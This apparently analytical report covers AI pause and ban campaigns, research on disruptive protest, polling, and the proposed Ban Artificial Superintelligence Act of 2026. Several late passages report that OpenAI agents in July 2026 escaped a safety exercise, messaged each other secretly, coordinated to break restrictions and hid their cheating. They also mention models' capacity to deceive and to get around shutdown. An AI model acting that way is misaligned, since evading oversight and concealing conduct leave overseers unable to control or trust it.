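Both companies race if they expect their rivals to race. If the rivals pause, the first company prefers to break its promise and the second prefers to keep it. Public promises could do a lot of good among companies of the second kind, since each hesitates to pause mainly because it doubts that the others will. Promises achieve little among companies of the first kind without inspections and penalties, so the campaigners would need something like PauseAI's treaty.

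Company leaders have at least begun to talk like the second kind. Altman said in late July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models. By then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington, in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international system for slowing development. Their request went beyond the conditional pause by involving governments. The leaders' statements are weak evidence of their intentions, though, because a company that wanted to win would have good reason to say the same things.

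### Freezes, treaties and democratic control

The next big campaign addressed its demand to Congress. Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions, called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), protesters in 50 cities and on college campuses wanted AI development paused so that the public and Congress could set rules for it. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, some with signs about data centres' water use.

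Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race, but not PauseAI or Stop AI. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke outside OpenAI, so by October that campaign was supporting a different demand from the one it had made in the spring. Congress could impose a freeze without any company's agreement, but it would bind only companies under US jurisdiction, whereas the July pledge was meant to cover the whole world.

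Irreplaceable modelled the walkout on the movement for a nuclear freeze. It tells supporters that experts called the idea naive, that a million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The comparison is useful because the freeze movement also wanted both sides to stop together under inspection. The two governments never agreed to the freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to scrap their medium-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI, which would be a small beginning if the precedent is a fair guide.

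The march planned for 14 November was to demand a treaty. The website of uncertain origin that uses Stop AI's name called for a treaty march that month. PauseAI's Washington branch, PauseAI DC, had already organised the *DC March for an AI Treaty*, from the Capitol to the State Department. The branch asked the department to begin negotiating a treaty "banning superhuman AI until it can be made safely and responsibly". It promised that the march would have a permit and would not block traffic. The event page lists seven people as having attended.

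On 5 December hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg through London to Downing Street. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the march, and Mills reports that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", but in its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug asked only for "greater democratic oversight and regulation", which a government could grant without pausing AI development. Pull the Plug had marched with PauseAI in February to call on executives to endorse a pause, so its partners seem to have affected its demands.

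### Whether demand and tactic go together

Protesters' demands do not reliably predict whether they break the law, although PauseAI and Stop AI alone might suggest that those who want a permanent ban do and those who want a pause do not. Extinction Rebellion, known for blocking roads, led a peaceful march for regulation. The students arrested at OpenAI's Washington building in August 2026 had asked for neither a pause nor a ban. Trazzi used both a hunger strike and a march to call for the same conditional pause.

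In less than two years, Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, blocked doors to get AGI banned, fasted lawfully to end the AI race, joined a lawful march for a conditional pause, and then went back to blocking doors. He does not seem to have changed his mind about AI between these protests. He was willing to use any non-violent method and support any demand that would slow AI companies down.

The two groups therefore differ over tactics mostly because of their rules and the people those rules attract. A group's demands may still be weakly connected to its tactics, since someone who expects extinction within a few years has more reason both to demand a ban and to risk jail for it. There are too few cases, and too many involve the same people, to rule out a stronger connection.

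Demands affect who can march together. Supporters of a permanent ban on AGI can join a march for a pause without giving anything up, because a pause would stop the same companies in the meantime. It is harder for supporters of a pause to join a march for a permanent ban, which would rule out the safe AI they hope to see one day. Joint protests therefore tend to adopt the weaker demand. That happened when PauseAI protested with No AGI in February 2024, and again in March 2026.

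## Studies of disruptive protest and polls on a pause or a ban

Stop AI's plan for winning a permanent ban is based on a study of civil resistance, the success of the British climate group Just Stop Oil, and opinion polls. PauseAI also cites polls. Much of this evidence comes from campaigns with very different goals, or from poll questions that do not distinguish a pause from a ban.

### The origin of the 3.5% figure

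The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan conducted the study. Chenoweth doubted that peaceful resistance worked better than armed revolt, and in 2006 Stephan suggested testing the idea. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

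These rules excluded the American civil rights movement, which wanted to change laws rather than remove the government. India's struggle for independence counted as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave.

*Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) explains that Chenoweth worked out the 3.5% figure later, while preparing a workshop for activists. Every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had succeeded, a finding Chenoweth announced in a 2013 talk. According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, the figure counts only the people at a campaign's largest single event, such as a mass demonstration, not everyone who took part over the years.

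Chenoweth has since found exceptions to the 3.5% rule. The uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and a campaign in Brunei also failed after passing 3.5%. Chenoweth (2024) writes in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that most successful nonviolent movements never reached the threshold. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen, from about 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% since 2010.

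Another of Chenoweth's cautions matters more for Stop AI. The campaigns in the data were not trying to reach 3.5%, because nobody had heard of the rule. They reached it after years of organising, and usually with far more supporters at home than in the streets. The turnout may therefore have reflected a campaign's strength rather than caused its success, and nobody knows whether the rule works for a group that sets out to reach 3.5%.

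### Toppling a government and changing a policy

Stop AI writes that the 3.5% figure is "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest", but it also calls reaching 3.5% its plan and says "we can stop AI development" if it does. It makes the research seem relevant by calling the American government tyrannical for refusing to protect people from AI. That is a complaint about one policy, and a government that neglects a danger can still be voted out, while most of the rulers in Chenoweth's data could not be.

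Matthews, who belonged to Extinction Rebellion and criticised it for relying on the same rule, points out that the original data contains no nonviolent campaign from the United States or Britain. In a 2016 interview, Chenoweth said "we don't know yet" whether campaigns against war or nuclear weapons and for social reforms succeed at similar rates.

There is good reason to expect protests against AI companies and elected governments to work differently from those that bring down rulers. Mass protest can bring down a ruler when the people who keep them in power change sides. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. AI companies do not need soldiers to train a model, and an elected government can survive a huge march by waiting or by granting part of what the marchers want.

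Engineers are probably the people whose defection could hurt an AI company most. According to Harvard Magazine, recent work by Chenoweth and colleagues found that a movement can succeed with very few protesters by winning over well-chosen members of an elite. If that applies to AI, resignations like Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic may matter more than the number of protesters. The finding would also favour PauseAI's policy of respectful dialogue with AI company staff over blocking their way to work.

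New Zealand's 2019 climate strike is a rough test of the rule in a democracy. About 170,000 people, 3.5% of the population, joined the strike on 27 September, and Greenpeace's New Zealand branch declared that this was "enough to change our world". Less than six weeks later parliament passed a law committing the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, but the government had introduced the bill in May, so the strike may have strengthened support for it without being the reason it passed.

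Reaching 3.5% of the US population would take about 12 million people. Stop AI brought about 20 to the opening of Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, so its turnout would have to grow 600,000-fold, or double about 19 times. PauseAI's British branch estimated that its own protests were doubling every seven months. At that rate, Stop AI would need 11 years, but it feared that AGI might arrive in one or two. Even the organisers of the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump claimed only about 7 million people nationwide on 18 October 2025, or 2% of the population.

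Matthews also describes a study that is closer to Stop AI's situation, because the protesters wanted institutions to change a policy. In the mid-1980s, American students built imitation shantytowns on campus to make their colleges sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The sociologist Sarah Soule found that colleges with shantytowns sold the investments more slowly than other colleges. The tactic spread anyway, because it attracted news coverage and students took the coverage as a sign of success. Students may have built shantytowns where administrators were already the most stubborn, so the study does not prove that the tactic backfired. But it is a warning for Stop AI, which has also cited worldwide attention as a success of its blockades.

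### Just Stop Oil and Britain's oil licences

Stop AI wrote that Just Stop Oil had "just won their first demand in the UK parliament" by using roadblocks and barricades, with far less than 1% of the population. The demand was that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Just Stop Oil began blocking oil terminals in the spring of 2022. Britain did later stop offering licences for new fields, so Stop AI is right about the outcome, but it leaves out how the change came about.

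The Conservative government faced most of the protests and kept issuing the licences the protesters opposed. It opened a new licensing round in October 2022 and was still awarding licences in May 2024. Labour, then in opposition, promised in 2023 to issue no licences for new fields, and it won the general election in July 2024. The policy changed because the government changed, and the election was decided mainly by living costs, public services and fatigue after 14 years of Conservative rule.

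Labour had other reasons for its promise. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, had published a plan for reaching net zero emissions by 2050 that needed no oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Established environmental groups had campaigned against new drilling for years. Keir Starmer, Labour's leader, had condemned Just Stop Oil's road blockades.

The protests may still have helped. They made licences a prominent issue in the year before Labour's promise, and one of Labour's donors, the green energy businessman Dale Vince, had also given money to Just Stop Oil. A party can adopt a demand while denouncing the protesters who publicised it. But no one can tell whether Labour would have made the promise without the roadblocks.

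The victory was also narrower than the one Stop AI wants. Labour's policy let existing fields keep producing, and in November 2025 the government decided to allow some further drilling next to them. This is closer to PauseAI's proposal, which would keep almost all existing AI models legal, than to a demand to destroy the models and close the companies.

In July 2024 a court jailed five protesters for four or five years for planning to block the M25, the motorway around London, though appeal judges later shortened the terms. Kaufmyn's sentence was much shorter, at 14 days. Social Change Lab's *Do disruptive protests work?* recounts that Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it was "hanging up the hi-vis" and stepping back from civil disobedience.

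### Experiments on the radical flank effect

Stop AI's blockades could help or harm PauseAI even if they never lead to a ban. The radical flank effect is the change that radical groups cause in support for a movement's moderate groups. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

The best-known experiments are by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They tested 2,772 people online, about 1,100 of them on animal rights and 1,650 on climate change. Each person read about one activist group, then a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings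 over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

When one group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more. Average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect.

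In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that the tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

The first group's demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to make a pause look reasonable, and any benefit to PauseAI comes from Stop AI's blockades. The blockades were much milder than throwing stones at cars, so the contrast with PauseAI's lawful protests should be weaker.

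Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design of their experiments also makes a positive result more likely. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the difference between them stand out. Someone who sees a blockade on the news and a march three months later may remember only that AI protesters cause trouble.

### Surveys around the M25 protests

A British research group, Social Change Lab, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. The pollster YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the protests and again afterwards, and 1,415 people answered both times. The survey covered Just Stop Oil, the moderate group Friends of the Earth, and climate policy.

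The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point on the awareness scale. This link would be unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.007).

The protests may not have caused the whole rise. Awareness went up by only 0.21 points on average, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying 0.21 by 0.09 gives a rise in support of about 0.02 points, while average support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.06, so on these figures the radical flank effect accounts for roughly a third of the increase. A UN climate summit held at the same time may explain much of the rest. Causation could also run the other way, if people who were warming to environmental groups paid more attention to the protests.

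Support for climate policies also rose, but not among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything, their support tended to fall slightly, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* show that one of these policies was ending new oil and gas licences, Just Stop Oil's own demand. The motorway protests therefore seem to have helped a moderate group a little without persuading people to support what the protesters wanted. Three earlier Social Change Lab surveys of about 2,000 people each found that protests in April 2022 had not reduced support for climate policies either.

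Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the M25 results in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson also worked on the 2022 experiments, so this study and those experiments are not fully independent.

Other researchers have not found the effect. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people read about protesters who blocked an office building or public transport, or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and policies such as a carbon tax, and the less willing they were to join the climate movement. A moderate group gained no support. This is the most worrying result for PauseAI because Stop AI did almost the same thing as the protesters who blocked the office building.

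Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a milder finding. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 British adults to read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. The blockade could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

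### Whether Stop AI helps PauseAI

In all of these studies, disruptive tactics made the people who used them less popular. The results differ on how the tactics affected the rest of the movement. All of the studies concern causes that the public already knew well. After the M25 protests, 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Stop AI is far less famous, and people who have never heard of it cannot compare PauseAI with it. If one American in 20 knew both groups, and the full effect of 0.14 standard deviations applied to each of those people, PauseAI's average gain across the population would be 0.007 standard deviations, too small for any ordinary poll to detect.

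Simpson and colleagues expect a moderate group to gain more from comparison with radicals if it publicly distances itself from them, as PauseAI has done. They expect the gain to shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the two are really one group. Headlines that call both PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI" make that easier, as do the groups' similar names.

Violence is a greater danger to PauseAI than blockades. Commons Library reports Chenoweth's finding that organised armed violence appears to lower an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success. Nobody has accused either AI group of organising violence, but the man charged with firebombing Sam Altman's home had used both groups' online forums, so news reports about him mentioned both. The blockades have probably made little difference to PauseAI so far, but a second attack by someone with links to either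 group could do PauseAI real harm.

The closest thing to evidence about AI itself is *Go Mobilize*, which compares the first AI protests, in 2023, with earlier campaigns against genetically modified crops. It concludes that a pause would be hard to win in the short run, mainly because the protesters lacked political allies. They have since gained some, including the 63 British politicians who signed PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind.

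### How the wording of a poll moves the result

PauseAI's 2024 proposal cited polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. YouGov found lower support in the week after the March 2023 pause letter, with 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the YouGov poll and found 51% in favour. Much of that difference probably comes from how the pollsters chose and weighted their samples, so a ten-point gap between two polls does not necessarily reflect a change in opinion.

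Stop AI cites a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that surveys Americans about AI, in which 63% wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. The table also lists later polls and polls that asked different questions.

| Source | Date and people asked | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI, citing the AI Policy Institute | September 2023, Americans | "Yes, regulators should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence" | 63% agreed |
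| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | 2023, Americans | Speed of AI development | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% uncertain |
| *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* | Published 2024, American partisans | A ban on AI | 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% chose one or the other |
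| Common Dreams | September 2026, US voters | A bill combining an AI pause with a ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| Ortutay and Sanders | October 2026, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The figure of 64% appears twice in the table and once in PauseAI's proposal, and it measures something different each time. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press (AP) report on a poll that the AP ran with the research centre NORC, it is the share of respondents who think AI is developing too fast. Someone can think that and want nothing more than stricter testing.

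A much larger share of people said "too fast" in that poll than in the 2023 AIMS survey, part of a series of American polls on attitudes to AI, but most of the difference may come from how the two surveys handled people who did not know. In 2023, 49% said "too fast" and 19% were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll picked one of the three speeds. Of the 81.5% who gave an opinion in 2023, 60% said "too fast".

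The Future of Life Institute's poll addresses the dispute between PauseAI and Stop AI most directly. Respondents who want to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe agree with PauseAI, and those who never want it agree with Stop AI. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) combines the two groups in its headline figure of 64%. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, describes that 64% as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, which counts people who said "never" as supporters of waiting.

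The press release also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% of respondents supported the current fast, unregulated development, so the 95% seems to be everyone else, presumably including people with no opinion. The institute campaigns for a prohibition and is PauseAI's largest funder, so there is more reason to be cautious about its summaries than about its raw results.

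The word "prohibition" can refer to either a temporary pause or a permanent ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. These conditions are close to PauseAI's two, although the wording sounds like Stop AI's.

Academic surveys often ask people whether they agree with separate statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes the statement "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans," along with others about regulation that slows AI down. A person can agree with all of them, so strong support for a ban does not mean that people prefer a ban to a slowdown. The researchers also averaged responses to the AGI statement with responses to one on large data centres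 and one on sentient robots, so the "banning" score measures more than opposition to AGI.

People will also support bans on technologies they have had little reason to think about. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 57.7% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and that support had risen by 2023.

Support is lower when polls ask about AI in general. The 39% and 28% in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) come from people who had read nothing about AI's dangers. People who first read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more willing to back a complete stop to AI's development and use. So opinion can shift with the news, and a poll taken just after an AI scandal may overstate lasting support. A complete stop goes further than Stop AI's ban on AGI but is close to the group's full proposal,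 which would also ban all AI-generated text and images.

In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A week or so earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported strong support for a bill that combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence. The two results are compatible if many voters see a pause as a way to slow development. It is unclear from the 68% figure whether voters supported the pause, the ban or both.

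Overall, the polls support PauseAI's position better than Stop AI's. Majorities want AI development to slow down, and a majority wants superhuman AI to be developed only once it is proven safe, or never. The two groups disagree about whether a ban should remain even after scientists have shown that superintelligence is safe, and none of the published figures shows how many people would want that. A pollster could find out by asking everyone who favours a ban.

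Stop AI argues that polls like these make its 3.5% target seem possible. If 64% of American adults, or roughly 170 million people, think AI is developing too fast, one in 14 of them would have to protest on the same day to reach the target of 12 million. Signing up to a campaign takes more effort than answering a poll, yet PauseAI's rally in November 2026 drew at best about one in 20 of the people who had signed up to its British campaign.

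## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its poll on 22 October 2025 together with the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition resembles Stop AI's demand, and the conditions for lifting it resemble PauseAI's. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined the two groups' demands differently, in a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

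### What the 2025 statement asks for

People disagreed on what to call the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as a ban until the technology is safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium, and the blogger thezvi titled a post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in the Future of Life Institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

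The words "not lifted before" mean that the prohibition must stay while scientists still disagree, but nobody has to lift it once they agree. People who want a permanent ban can therefore sign without contradicting themselves, as can those who want a temporary one. The press release quotes signatories with both views. Yoshua Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far" and thought that by definition nobody could understand or control it. If Fry is right, scientists will never reach a consensus and the prohibition will be permanent. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

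The statement asks for less than PauseAI in two ways. It requires public support for building a superintelligence but not democratic control over it afterwards, so voters could approve the project once and leave a single company in charge of the result. It also applies only to AI that would significantly outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies could keep training larger models until they came close to that point, whereas PauseAI wants to stop them much earlier.

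### How the bill defines superintelligence

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They changed the bill's definition of superintelligence between those dates.

Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that only matches people is an AGI, so the announced ban also covered AGI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself uses a narrower definition, under which a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Stop AI has similarly narrowed its demand from a ban on AGI to a ban on superintelligence.

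The ban's scope depends largely on which people an AI system has to outperform. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored about 86% on the MMLU exam. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the exam, reported that ordinary people recruited online scored 34.5% and estimated that specialists would score about 90% in their own subjects. If officials compared AI with the average person across many such tests, today's leading models could already be illegal. If they compared it with the best expert in each field, the ban would apply to fewer systems, perhaps only to future ones.

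The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its scores. This criterion describes the danger directly, but nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets it, so a regulator needs signs that appear earlier and are easier to measure.

The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics. Stan, relying on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is a much weaker rule than a ban.

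A literal ban on the capacity to deceive would be very broad. It would cover poker programs, which learned to bluff years ago and are neither large nor general. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke out of a safety exercise in July 2026 tried to hide their cheating, so the ban would also cover existing models from at least one leading company. Sanders and Casar also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. That suggests a company could keep a model if it removed those capabilities, though developers do not know how to reliably remove the capacity to deceive from a general model.

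### Whether anyone could lift the ban

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, uses the phrase "permanently ban". Neither the announcement nor the sponsors' summary mentions any safety finding that would end the ban or any power for the new department to waive it. Congress could end the ban only by changing the law.

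The Act matches what Stop AI wants, except that Stop AI would staff its agency with people who believe nobody can solve the control problem. Sanders and Casar would instead create an advisory board of AI experts to give the department independent scientific advice. If researchers found a convincing way to control a superintelligence, the board could tell the department, and Congress would have an honest opinion to consider.

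The sponsors' reasons for the ban do not require it to be permanent. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban those "too powerful to control". A superintelligence that people could fully control would fit neither description but would still be illegal. Sanders and Casar also say they are holding OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to their promises to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. But each company promised only to wait for better safeguards, which supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban.

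Some of the bill's supporters seem to be in a similar position. Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Someone who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right has a reason to want the ban lifted one day, but may still prefer a permanent ban to no law, since a later Congress can repeal it.

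### What would end the pause

The pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. PauseAI uses the same threshold, as does Stop AI for its first cap. Since the largest training runs now probably use hundreds of times as much compute, all frontier training in the United States would stop. A company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which needed about a third of the threshold.

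According to Stan, the pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, but MeriTalk reports that it would last until Congress established the rules. Under the sponsors' announcement, the regulator would set the rules, so Stan's version is more likely to be right. The condition MeriTalk describes resembles one in an earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would have stopped the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

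Sanders and Casar would end the pause once an office had opened and published its rules, whether or not AI was safe by then. PauseAI would wait until researchers knew how to build safe systems, however long that took. The office's rules might be strict enough to keep the most dangerous projects from starting, but the pause would end even if they were weak.

The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives some idea of how long the pause might last. Congress created the bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, but the Senate did not confirm a director until that July. A similar timetable would mean a pause of two and a half to three years. If "fully staffed" is taken literally, the pause could last much longer, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

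The president would strongly influence when the pause ended. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving senior posts empty, while one who wanted faster development could quickly fill them with people who would write permissive rules. This would make the president an easy target for commercial or military pressure to end the pause early.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. PauseAI similarly wants companies to need approval, but from an international agency and before training. A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, which would help if its inspectors had good access to the companies.

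### Penalties, and a comparison with the groups' demands

Anyone who tried to break or get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could force a company that did so to dissolve, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill includes prison sentences, which neither group's plan does, as both concentrate on companies and hardware. It would dissolve only companies that broke the new law, while Stop AI would close OpenAI even if it complied. The bill also leaves out Stop AI's demands to destroy models at GPT-4's level, ban AI-generated text and images, and let professions vote on AI tools. It would, however, have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which could include models already on sale if officials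 compared AI with the average person.

| Provision | Beside PauseAI's proposal | Beside Stop AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Stricter, because a proof of safety would not end it | Just as permanent, but weaker general-purpose systems could stay legal |
| Pause above 10²⁵ operations | Same compute limit, but the pause ends when rules exist | Stop AI wants these systems destroyed and never replaced |
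| Charters and approval before release | Similar, but national and without a veto for other countries | Stop AI would grant no permission at all |
| International agreements and export controls | The United States would act before a treaty existed | Goes further, since Stop AI planned no negotiations |
| Prison and forced dissolution | Harsher on individuals and companies | Adds prison, but spares companies that obey |

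Congress cannot pass a treaty by itself, so the bill would require the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. American policy would also include coordination with allies and export controls. Stop AI's plan did not include this international step.

The reports by Cappelletti and Roll Call do not quote PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI, and Sanders's announcement does not mention them. Judging by their proposals, each group would find something to support and something to dislike in the bill. The ban is very close to the permanent global ban on superintelligence that Stop AI demanded in January 2026, except that it would apply only in the United States. The pause is close to what PauseAI asked of individual countries in 2024 and 2025. But PauseAI's leaders have since promised "never a unilateral pause", and a permanent ban would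 rule out the safe superintelligence that PauseAI is willing to wait for. PauseAI could support the bill as a first step towards a treaty, as it supported the conditional pause at the London march.

### Vague crimes and hidden training

A definition that leaves room for judgement is dangerous in a criminal law because American courts can strike down one that does not tell people clearly what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because nobody could say reliably which crimes counted as violent. An engineer facing 20 years in prison for building something better than people "in most domains or tasks" could argue that this definition is also too vague. The department could reduce the problem by publishing a list of tests and a threshold score, though companies might then train their models to score just below it.

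The limit on operations is much clearer because a company can calculate the number before it starts training, and easier to enforce because large training runs are hard to hide. But the limit applies only to the pause. The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so as training methods improve, an inspector who relied on the number of operations could miss the system the ban is mainly meant to prevent.

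Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the bill, telling Roll Call that a "more measured approach is necessary". He took this position even though he had called three weeks earlier for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China to end reckless competition.

### Lost benefits and competition with China

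The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the most direct case against the bill on the day it was announced. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks were speculative. It wanted safety research to continue alongside development.

Casar answered the general complaint about lost benefits by saying that the bill would not pause all AI, and that AI might lead to "medical breakthroughs". This reply holds for a program that reads scans, but it is less convincing for the largest general models, because a pause would delay any medical research their successors could do.

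The sponsors cite the July incident to answer the charge that their concerns are speculative. By their account, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This shows that a leading company can lose control of its systems for a time. It is good evidence for monitoring and a pause, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because a failure in 2026 can't show that every later method of control will fail.

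ITIF also objects that the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage, since China will not stop "simply because the United States does". The history of the consumer bureau suggests the pause might last two and a half years. If the compute used for top models kept growing 4.5-fold a year elsewhere, foreign developers could increase theirs about 43-fold during the pause, while American companies could not increase theirs. Export controls on chips would slow foreign developers, but an American lead shorter than the pause could still disappear.

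Sanders proposes diplomacy with China. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had understood the need to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now". He also urged Donald Trump to discuss a superintelligence ban with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, who was visiting Washington that week. Reagan did sign a treaty with Gorbachev in 1987, but the United States had not stopped deploying missiles first. It began placing new ones in Europe in 1983 and removed them after the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its own. The example is better support for a halt by both sides, which is PauseAI's position, than for a pause that starts in one country.

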